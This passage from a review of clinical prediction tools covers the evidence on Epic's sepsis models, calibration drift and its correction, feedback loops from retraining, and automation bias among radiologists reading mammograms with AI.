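Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the fixed formula with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients' data. Epic also switched its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international standard based on suspected infection and organ damage. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

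The new version is better. In a 2025 study of one emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the original. Wong and colleagues then tested both on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Across those systems, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

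The University of Michigan took part in this study too, which allows a comparison with 2021, though only a rough one because the two studies defined sepsis differently. At thresholds that gave both models a specificity of 83%, the new model's sensitivity was 60% and the old model's was 33%, so the new one caught nearly twice the share of sepsis cases for the same rate of false alarms. But the new score is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the new model's sensitivity there to about 42%.

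Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Clinicians never saw the scores and couldn't react to them, which makes this a cleaner test than one with live alerts. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. It did not fall when they discarded predictions made after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they discarded those made after the first lactate order. The timing problem is therefore much smaller than it was, though perhaps not gone.

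The AUC of 0.89 is also partly due to easy cases. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and the model can easily score someone with a sprained ankle lower than someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. False alarms remained common. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

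Another problem is that most evaluations count patients rather than the alerts nurses have to deal with. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 31,951 hospitalisations at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. The usual approach, which counts each patient once by their highest score, gave an AUC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for each true one. Evaluating the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one.

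Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert fatigue. The AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Muting can fail because patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alert. If one appears at 8:00, the software sends no more alerts until 16:00, even if the patient starts to deteriorate at 14:00. Many hospitals would probably get better results than these, because Tufts used the version without local retraining. At Mass General Brigham, where the model was retrained, the AUC for predictions of sepsis within eight hours was 0.84. None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the new model saves lives.

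### TREWS and COMPOSER

Two other sepsis tools have better evidence on deaths. The first is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers studied at five hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which reviews the results, 6,877 patients in the study met the criteria for sepsis. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

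This is encouraging, but every patient in the comparison had an alert. It compares prompt responses with slow or absent ones, so it provides little evidence about what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians may respond faster on a well-staffed ward, for example, where patients would do better anyway.

The second tool, COMPOSER, is a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego. In *Impact of a Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Model on Quality of Care and Survival*, Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared sepsis deaths in two emergency departments before and after its launch and found that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards. Unlike the TREWS study, this one compares patients with and without the tool, but it has the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of Epic's model. Neither tool's mortality result comes from a randomised trial.

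TREWS and COMPOSER differ from Epic's first model in ways that could matter. TREWS asks a clinician to evaluate each alert and either confirm or dismiss it. In a companion study, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Hospitals can therefore measure alert fatigue, because they can see at once if the evaluation rate starts to fall. COMPOSER checks whether a patient resembles those in its training data and, if not, labels the case indeterminate instead of giving a score. Challen and colleagues recommended this safeguard against unsafe failure modes. COMPOSER's alerts go to nurses, who can record that treatment is already under way or notify a doctor.

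It is hard to know how much of the benefit comes from these features and how much from better predictions or more attention to sepsis in general. Many kinds of alert seem to help somewhat. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced a sepsis alert.

### An earlier workflow failure

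Even software that makes no predictions can disrupt care. In 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh replaced handwritten orders for drugs and tests with a commercial electronic system. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han et al., 2005) covers 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals. Mortality was 2.8% in the 13 months before the change and 6.6% in the 5 months after it.

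The researchers pointed to delays. Staff used to write orders while a critically ill child was still on the way, but the new system didn't accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Entering an order on a computer also took longer than writing one by hand, and kept staff away from the bedside.

Other hospitals had different results. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found no increase in deaths when a children's hospital in Seattle introduced the same system in its intensive care unit. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) reported a 20% fall in mortality after a children's hospital at Stanford introduced electronic ordering. All three were before-and-after studies, so other changes may account for some of the differences. But the contrast between Pittsburgh and Seattle, which used the same product, suggests that much depended on how each hospital fitted the system into clinical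 work.

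## Performance drift: kidney injury models in US veterans' hospitals

A model can pass its early tests and then become less accurate, unlike Epic's first sepsis model, which did poorly from the start. This happened to a group of kidney injury models in US veterans' hospitals, which Challen and colleagues used as their example of distributional shift. Over nine years, the models kept ranking patients by risk of kidney injury about as well as before, but they increasingly overstated that risk.

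### Nine years of kidney predictions

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. When it begins in hospital, doctors can sometimes remove the cause, such as a drug that harms the kidneys, so an early warning could be useful. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict the condition, using records of patients admitted to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. Some were forms of logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. Others used machine-learning methods, such as a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The researchers then tested the same models on admissions from the next nine years.

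*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that discrimination remained stable, with an AUC of roughly 0.75 throughout. But the share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all seven models predicted too many injuries. This overprediction grew from year to year in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. The older regression methods therefore drifted more, although Challen and colleagues presented the study as a case of drift in machine learning.

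Davis and colleagues found that overprediction grew as the injury rate fell. The differences between methods coincided with changes in how strongly each risk factor was linked to kidney injury.

The ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. Davis, Lasko and colleagues applied the same approach to deaths within 30 days in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), work that also formed part of Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017). There, one form of logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025) describes a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite result, in which logistic regression stayed almost perfectly calibrated on later patients while the tree-based models gave predictions that were too extreme. A hospital therefore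 can't avoid drift just by choosing the right kind of algorithm.

Drift can also be much larger than it was in the veterans' hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the beginning, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% but only 2.8% died, so the model overstated the risk by a factor of 2.7. Its AUC showed no steady decline. Surgeons were operating on older patients, which raised the predicted risk, but the model did not account for improvements in anaesthesia and aftercare. Those improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on older patients.

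### Inputs, prevalence and the relation between them

To explain these failures, let *x* stand for everything the model receives about a patient, such as age, drugs and blood results. Let *y* be 1 if the patient develops the condition and 0 if not.

*P(x)*, the mix of patients, changes when, for example, a hospital opens a ward for the elderly. A well-calibrated model can stay well calibrated if an 80-year-old with given blood results has the same risk as before, but it may do worse if its training data included few 80-year-olds.

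*P(y|x)* is the risk for a patient with given characteristics. It changes when treatment improves or a disease behaves differently, and the model can then be wrong even about patients like those it was trained on. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before there was a vaccine, which would badly overestimate the risk of death among vaccinated patients.

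*P(y)* is the prevalence, the share of all patients who develop the condition. It depends on the other two:

*P(y = 1) = sum over all x of P(y = 1 | x) × P(x)*

The prevalence of kidney injury can therefore fall because healthier patients arrive or because similar patients face a lower risk. In the veterans' hospitals, the patient population grew older and more patients had diabetes or a history of cancer, which should have led to more kidney injuries. There were fewer, so the risk for a patient with given characteristics probably fell.

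### How to correct for a change in prevalence

A hospital can correct the predictions with a single multiplication if it assumes that only the proportion of patients with the condition has changed, and that patients with and without it look the same as before. In symbols, *P(y)* changes while *P(x|y)* stays constant.

The correction uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of having the condition are:

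*odds given x = [P(x | y = 1) ÷ P(x | y = 0)] × prevalence odds*

Under the assumption, the part in square brackets stays the same. Only the prevalence odds need replacing:

*new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)*

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk, and prevalence has fallen from 10% to 5% since its developers built it.

1. The old odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
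2. The old prevalence odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111, and the new ones are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. Their ratio is 0.474.
3. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.474 = 0.118.
4. The new probability is 0.118 ÷ 1.118, or about 10.6%.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the patients' ranking by predicted risk or the AUC. Without it, doctors who act on any predicted risk of 10% or more would now treat patients whose real risk is only 5%.

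In the veterans' hospitals, adjusting for the fall in the kidney injury rate from 7.7% to 6.2% would lower a predicted risk of 20% to about 16.5%. This correction is modest for nine years, but it relies on an assumption that probably didn't hold, because the links between risk factors and kidney injury had also changed.

The correction can do harm when prevalence changed because the mix of patients changed. Suppose that 80-year-olds have a 20% risk, 50-year-olds have a 5% risk, and a third of the patients are 80. The prevalence is 10%. If two-thirds of the patients are 80 the next year, the prevalence rises to 15%, but the model is still right about each age group. The formula would wrongly raise an 80-year-old's predicted risk from 20% to 28%. The hospital should therefore compare predictions with outcomes within groups of similar patients before applying the correction.

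### Changes in codes, scanners and software

Some drift has nothing to do with patients' health. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists changes in coding practice and laboratory equipment among the causes. If a laboratory starts to report a blood test in different units and nobody adjusts the software, every patient may suddenly look ill. This failure is easier to repair than most because the hospital can correct the unit conversion without changing the model.

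A hospital can also cause drift by using a model on different patients. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center used to predict suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, clinicians had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have such thoughts or make an attempt. In February 2021 the number rose to about 136, because the medical centre had begun using the model on a much broader group of patients. It was still about 22 among the original group, but someone who saw only the overall figure might have concluded that the model had broken down.

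New scanners have caused problems for AI in breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 women whom the UK's National Health Service (NHS) had screened in 2015 and 2016. The software recommended further tests for 6.3% of women scanned on an older machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model by the same manufacturer.

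In 2023 the researchers ran the software at 12 London screening sites, using a threshold set on the older data and without letting it affect anyone's care. After about two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers raised the threshold, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the software still ranked women well, but the old threshold no longer had the same effect. The kidney models had a similar problem, but here the researchers could see it within weeks because they could count recalls without waiting for cancers. The London AUC is less certain than it looks, because the data included only 73 cancers, all found during that round of screening.

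*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) is consistent with these results, and describes most earlier evaluations as limited to a single site with one kind of device. A threshold that works in such a study may need adjusting at another hospital, or at the same hospital after it buys a new machine.

Vendors also change the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) notes that companies regularly update approved mammography products, and mentions a comparison of two successive versions in which the newer one was more sensitive than human readers. An update may well improve the product, but if the new version gives everyone slightly higher scores, a hospital that keeps its old threshold will recall more women.

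Language models make performance drift harder to track. A chatbot's operator can replace the underlying model without changing the interface. The answers are usually free text, so a hospital has no predicted risk to compare with outcomes. It can instead keep a fixed set of clinical questions with agreed answers and rerun them after every update. A total score isn't enough. If the old version answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 920, the new version may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40. Doctors who had learned where the old version was weak won't know about the 40 new errors. The hospital also needs to ask each question several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

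### The surge in sepsis alerts during COVID-19

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the original Epic sepsis model in four health systems, aligning each hospital's counts by the date of its first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
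|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

Part of the increase arose because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which kept many healthier patients away. If none of those absent patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the daily share to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The further rise to 21% must have come from sicker patients or from the model responding to COVID-19 as if it were sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study can't show how many of the additional alerts were false. It does show that staff had 43% more alerts to handle when they had little attention to spare. Even correct alerts could mislead them, because hospitals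 had designed their response to alerts mainly for bacterial sepsis.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A successful model can seem to be failing, because a prediction appears false when it prompts a doctor to prevent the outcome. Retraining the model on the resulting records can cause harm. Suppose a hospital gives preventive treatment to every patient whose predicted risk of kidney injury is above 30%, and the treatment halves that risk.

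1. The model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk. Doctors treat them, and 20 develop an injury instead of 40.
2. An auditor compares the 40 predicted injuries with the 20 that occurred, and concludes that the model overstates risk by a factor of two.
3. The hospital retrains the model on these records. The new version gives similar patients a 20% risk.
4. Because 20% is below the threshold, the next 100 patients get no preventive treatment, and 40 of them develop an injury.

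The first model estimated the risk without treatment, which doctors needed to decide whom to treat. The second estimated the risk with treatment, but the hospital used it as if it were the first. The underlying problem, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, is that nobody observes what would have happened to treated patients without treatment.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of feedback using 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two US health systems. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes three scenarios, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results. In the first scenario, a hospital used a model that predicted death, then retrained it on data from patients whose care it had influenced. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.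 In the second, a hospital used a kidney injury model and then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because kidney injury can lead to death, so the first model had already changed the outcomes used to train the second. In the third, a hospital introduced both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These results come from a simulation, so they depend on assumptions about how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. A model that doctors mostly ignore will have little effect on its own training data. For example, sepsis alerts that clinicians skip don't help patients, but they leave the records mostly unchanged. The problem should be worst for accurate models that lead to effective treatment.

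Vaid and colleagues recommended that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction influenced, so that developers can account for it later. This is hard because the software can log that an alert appeared, but not whether a doctor would have ordered the same treatment without it.

A pessimistic prediction can instead help cause the outcome it predicts. In Challen and colleagues' cancer example, a poor prognosis leads doctors to offer palliative care. Suppose the model gives 100 such patients an 80% risk of dying within a year, but only 50 would die if they had curative treatment. If they all receive palliative care instead, 80 die. The auditor finds 80 predicted deaths and 80 actual ones, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. Neither the audit nor retraining the model would reveal that curative treatment could have prevented 30 of those deaths.

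With routine monitoring, a hospital can therefore get a false alarm about a helpful model and approve a harmful one. To separate the effects, it needs outcomes for similar patients whose doctors did not see the prediction. It could get them by running the model before launch without showing doctors the scores, or by showing the scores for only some randomly chosen patients. The second approach gives better evidence but is hard to justify once doctors believe the scores save lives.

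### AI-written notes in later training data

The records can also change because software writes them. Suppose an AI-drafted report describes a scan as normal when the patient has a small pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. If the radiologist signs the draft, the error enters the record. A developer who later trains a model on those records will teach it that such scans are normal.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens when this continues for several rounds. They trained a language model on real clinical text and used it to generate new text. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on the artificial text and used that copy to generate the next batch. They repeated this until they had four generations of models that had not been trained on any real notes. Using a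 fresh copy each time ensured that any decline came from the data and not from prolonged training.

In a test with 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200. By the fourth generation, the sampled reports still mentioned common diagnoses such as pneumonia, but no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. Rare findings can disappear because small losses add up over generations. If a finding appears in 1% of reports and each generation mentions it only 70% as often as the one before, it will appear in about 0.24% after four generations.

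The rate at which the models issued reassuring reports despite life-threatening disease tripled, to 40%. Physicians who did not know which generation had produced the documents judged them clinically useless after two generations.

Simple checks of the text could miss the decline. When the researchers used a larger model on 1,000 notes from glaucoma patients, terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. The vocabulary more than tripled, which might look like an improvement, but much of the growth was irrelevant words.

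This experiment is close to a worst case because hospitals don't train models only on unedited AI text. Real records mix human and AI writing, and clinicians correct at least some of the drafts. The radiology test also used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A study by He and colleagues found that mixing in real data and filtering out poor text preserved much of the variety, but generating more artificial text did not. A hospital's most useful precaution is probably to label which passages software drafted and which a clinician changed. Without these labels, developers can't reliably tell them apart years later.

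### How to detect drift from outcomes

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare predictions with what happened. The hospital has to store each prediction when the software makes it, then wait for the outcome. A kidney injury shows up in blood tests within days, but a prediction of 30-day readmission takes a month to check. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that the first screening had missed. Outcome records may also be incomplete. At Vanderbilt, a patient readmitted to a different hospital could look like one who stayed well.

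The simplest calibration check divides the number of observed cases by the number expected. If a model predicts 77 kidney injuries and 62 occur, the ratio is 0.81. The hospital should also calculate the ratio separately for low-, medium- and high-risk patients, because an overestimate in one group can cancel out an underestimate in another.

These checks are less reliable when there are few cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller of the two outcome groups. If 6.2% of admissions involve kidney injury, a hospital would need about 1,600 admissions to collect 100 cases. Screening finds breast cancer in roughly 8 of every 1,000 women, so collecting 100 cases would require screening about 12,500 women. Accuracy also varies from one period to the next. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*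 (2026) mentions a COVID-19 model whose AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in its first 19 weeks of use, averaging about 0.70.

A cumulative-sum chart helps to tell a steady change from ordinary variation. Instead of judging each month separately, it adds up small differences until they become too large to ignore. Suppose that a model predicts 77 kidney injuries a month among 1,000 admissions. The hospital allows for a shortfall of 5 a month, and investigates if the running total passes 40:

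*new total = old total + expected − observed − 5, or 0 if the result is negative*

| Month | Expected | Observed | Added to total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 77 | 64 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 77 | 61 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 77 | 66 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 77 | 62 | 10 | 37 |
| 6 | 77 | 61 | 11 | 48 |

Chance alone would often move a month's count by about 8 in either direction, so no single month is remarkable. But six low months in a row are very unlikely to be chance, and the chart raises an alarm in the sixth. A lower limit would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms. This chart detects only overprediction, so the hospital needs a second one, with expected and observed reversed, to detect underprediction.

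Someone still has to interpret an alarm. Vanderbilt also monitored a readmission model called LACE+, and in the last year of the study the ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have started to fall. Davis and colleagues point out that this could mean the model had become less accurate or the hospital had become better at keeping patients well. The hospital used the model to judge the quality of its care, so if it recalibrated the model every time care improved, the ratio would no longer show the improvement.

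### What input monitoring can miss

Because outcomes arrive late, some researchers monitor the inputs instead. They compare recent data with older data and look for a difference larger than chance would produce. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. A program had already predicted whether each image showed any of 14 kinds of abnormality. The researchers used a separate neural network to compress each image into 512 numbers, combined these with the predictions, and tested whether recent combinations differed from earlier ones.

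The method detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, while the program's average AUC hardly changed. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 abnormalities, so the steady AUC doesn't show whether the program would have helped doctors recognise it. The researchers had also used another program to extract the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and drift could have affected that program too.

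Input monitoring needs many images. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of men, the change was never significant in samples of 500 images, and in samples of 4,000 it became significant only after an increase of 40%. A large hospital might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months. The method also detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but missed increases in patients over 65 until they reached 30%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, which is worrying because older patients made up 62% of the total.

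An alarm about inputs doesn't prove that patients are at risk. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers that two chest X-ray programs used to represent each image, without changing the programs' predictions or accuracy. A monitor that tracked those internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the predictions raised none.

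The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. Suppose a new drug prevents half of all kidney injuries. The patients look the same as before and the model gives them the same predictions, so neither kind of monitor detects anything. But the probability of injury for a given patient, *P(y|x)*, has halved, so every prediction is about twice as high as it should be. A hospital can detect this only by checking outcomes. Input monitoring is therefore best used as an early warning to check outcomes sooner, not as a replacement for checking them.

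It can also show when the patients a hospital audits no longer match the patients it treats. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a program makes errors in 8% of men and 20% of women, and 90% of the patients are men. An auditor who reviews 90 men and 10 women each month finds an error rate of about 9%. If the patients later become 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but an auditor who keeps reviewing 90 men and 10 women will still find about 9%.

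### Recalibrating or retraining the model

Once a hospital has confirmed that a model has drifted, it should first look for a technical fault, such as a changed code or unit. If there is none, the simplest repair is recalibration, which adjusts the predictions without changing the model behind them. A common method uses the logarithm of the odds:

*new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds*

The number *a* moves all the predictions up or down. With *b* at 1 and *a* at −0.75, the formula gives the same result as the earlier correction for a fall in prevalence from 10% to 5%. If *b* is below 1, very high and very low predictions move closer to the middle, which helps if they have become too extreme. The hospital estimates only two numbers, so it needs far less data than it would to build a new model.

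As long as *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk. It therefore can't help if the ranking is wrong, for example because a drug that was once associated with high risk no longer is. The developer then has to retrain the model, which takes more data. Both methods can go wrong if the model has already influenced the records they use, as the example of the 100 treated patients shows for recalibration, so a hospital should find out how the model affects treatment before using either.

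It makes sense to try recalibrating a model before retraining it fully. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) describes statistical tests that use the data to choose between the two. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (2021) cites work on EuroSCORE in which several ways of updating the model improved it by similar amounts. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026), a review of newer kidney models, suggests that local recalibration matters more than a complex design when a model moves to another hospital.

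The veterans' study argued against relying only on a fixed schedule of one or two updates a year. A model may need no updates for three years and then need an urgent correction, as the COVID-19 alerts showed. However, Davis and colleagues note that a vendor's licence can forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain a model, and that smaller hospitals often lack the patients and statisticians to do it well. A hospital that cannot correct the model itself can report the problem to the vendor and, if the drift is serious, switch the model off while it waits.

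An update can also mislead the model's users. A doctor who has learned over several years to act when the score reaches 20% may see similar patients score 10.6% after a recalibration and wrongly conclude that their risk has fallen. After each update, one widely used surgical risk calculator displays a banner with a notice to expect different predictions and a request to report any concerns.

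## Automation complacency in reading mammograms

Software can stay accurate and still become less safe if its users check it less. Breast screening is a good place to study this because the work is repetitive, cancers are rare, and follow-up eventually reveals many missed cancers. In a laboratory study, experienced readers overlooked far more cancers when AI software failed to mark them. But in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it.

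### Why people check reliable systems less

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of how people use automated systems and explained complacency by attention. People can't attend fully to everything, so they take attention away from whatever seems to need it least, such as a system that almost always works. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention.

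Suppose a radiologist has 80 mammograms to read before her clinic starts. The software marks suspicious areas, and she has to examine them. Searching the rest of each image takes time and almost never turns up anything. If she shortens that search, she finishes earlier and nothing bad seems to happen. If she misses a cancer, she may not find out for a year or more, so each uneventful day gives her a reason to search a little less.

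Better software strengthens that reason. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, and the software marks 1,000 mammograms, including 54 of the 60 with cancer. The other 9,000 mammograms contain 6 cancers, or 1 in 1,500. If a new version marks 57 of the 60, the figure drops to 1 in 3,000. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would come across an unmarked cancer about three times a year with the old version and once or twice with the new one.

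Signals this rare are hard to catch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes research in which people got worse at noticing infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watched for them. It also notes that operators of extremely reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, though they still caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

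Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. A likely reason is that expertise helps a radiologist recognise a tumour when she looks at it, but complacency affects whether and how long she looks.

Checking less isn't always a mistake. By the usual definitions, people are complacent only if they check less than they should and perform worse as a result. A radiologist who spends less time on mammograms the AI hasn't marked and more on difficult ones might find more cancers overall. Shorter reading times are therefore weak evidence of complacency unless missed cancers increase too.

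### Older computer-aided detection

Radiologists had software that marked mammograms long before the current generation of AI. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recalls that older computer-aided detection (CADe) software won approval and reimbursement in the United States, and that clinics adopted it widely. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. Pesapane blames both the technology and the way radiologists read alongside it. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), several studies suggested that CADe could make radiologists perform worse.

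For example, suppose a program puts one false mark on each of 1,000 mammograms and correctly marks 4 of the 5 cancers among them. Only 4 of its 1,004 marks are right, so radiologists learn to dismiss marks quickly. If they dismiss some of the 4 correct marks too, the program would do little good even when it is right. If they also search unmarked areas less, they become more likely to miss the fifth cancer than they would be without the program.

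### Wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to incorrect advice. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The system suggested the correct category for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

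| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, got fewer than half of these cases right. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

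These figures probably exaggerate the effect in practice. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, no patient depended on the answers, and 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, which Sánchez notes is far more than in clinical use. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. If the inexperienced group would have got 60% right without help, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer, since "negative" and "benign" both lead to routine screening. The study is good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience can be misled, but not of how often this happens.

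Experts may catch an AI's false marks more easily than its missed lesions, because a false mark gives them a specific spot to inspect and reject. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false AI marks. With those marks, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal dropped from 63% to 23%, but it stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

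### Cancers without a mark

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, treat missing advice and wrong advice as separate kinds of error. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied missing advice in mammography, using a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with AI, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked both times. Forty of the women had cancer, and the software had missed it in 14 of those women.

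On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers found to 5 or 6. The drop wasn't a loss of skill, because the same readers had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier. Memory probably doesn't explain it either, since remembering a case should have helped them the second time.

The readers' specificity on normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, in which six of the ten readers marked an area for recall when they read alone. The software marked three areas with suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100, and with its help only two readers marked an area for recall. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

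Eye tracking showed that on cancers the AI hadn't marked correctly, readers paused to look at a spot 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues interpreted this as reduced search effort. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why the share of missed cancers doubled. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. The better results on normal mammograms fit this explanation, because readers who rely on the software to decide whom to recall will recall fewer women when its scores are low. If readers are dismissing tumours they have looked at, telling them to search for longer won't solve the whole problem.

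The study was small and tested one product. Cancers the software missed made up 23% of the cases, but in real screening they would probably make up fewer than 1 in 1,000. The readers had little experience with AI, so the effect appeared without months of use. It might grow with use, or shrink as readers learn where the software is weak.

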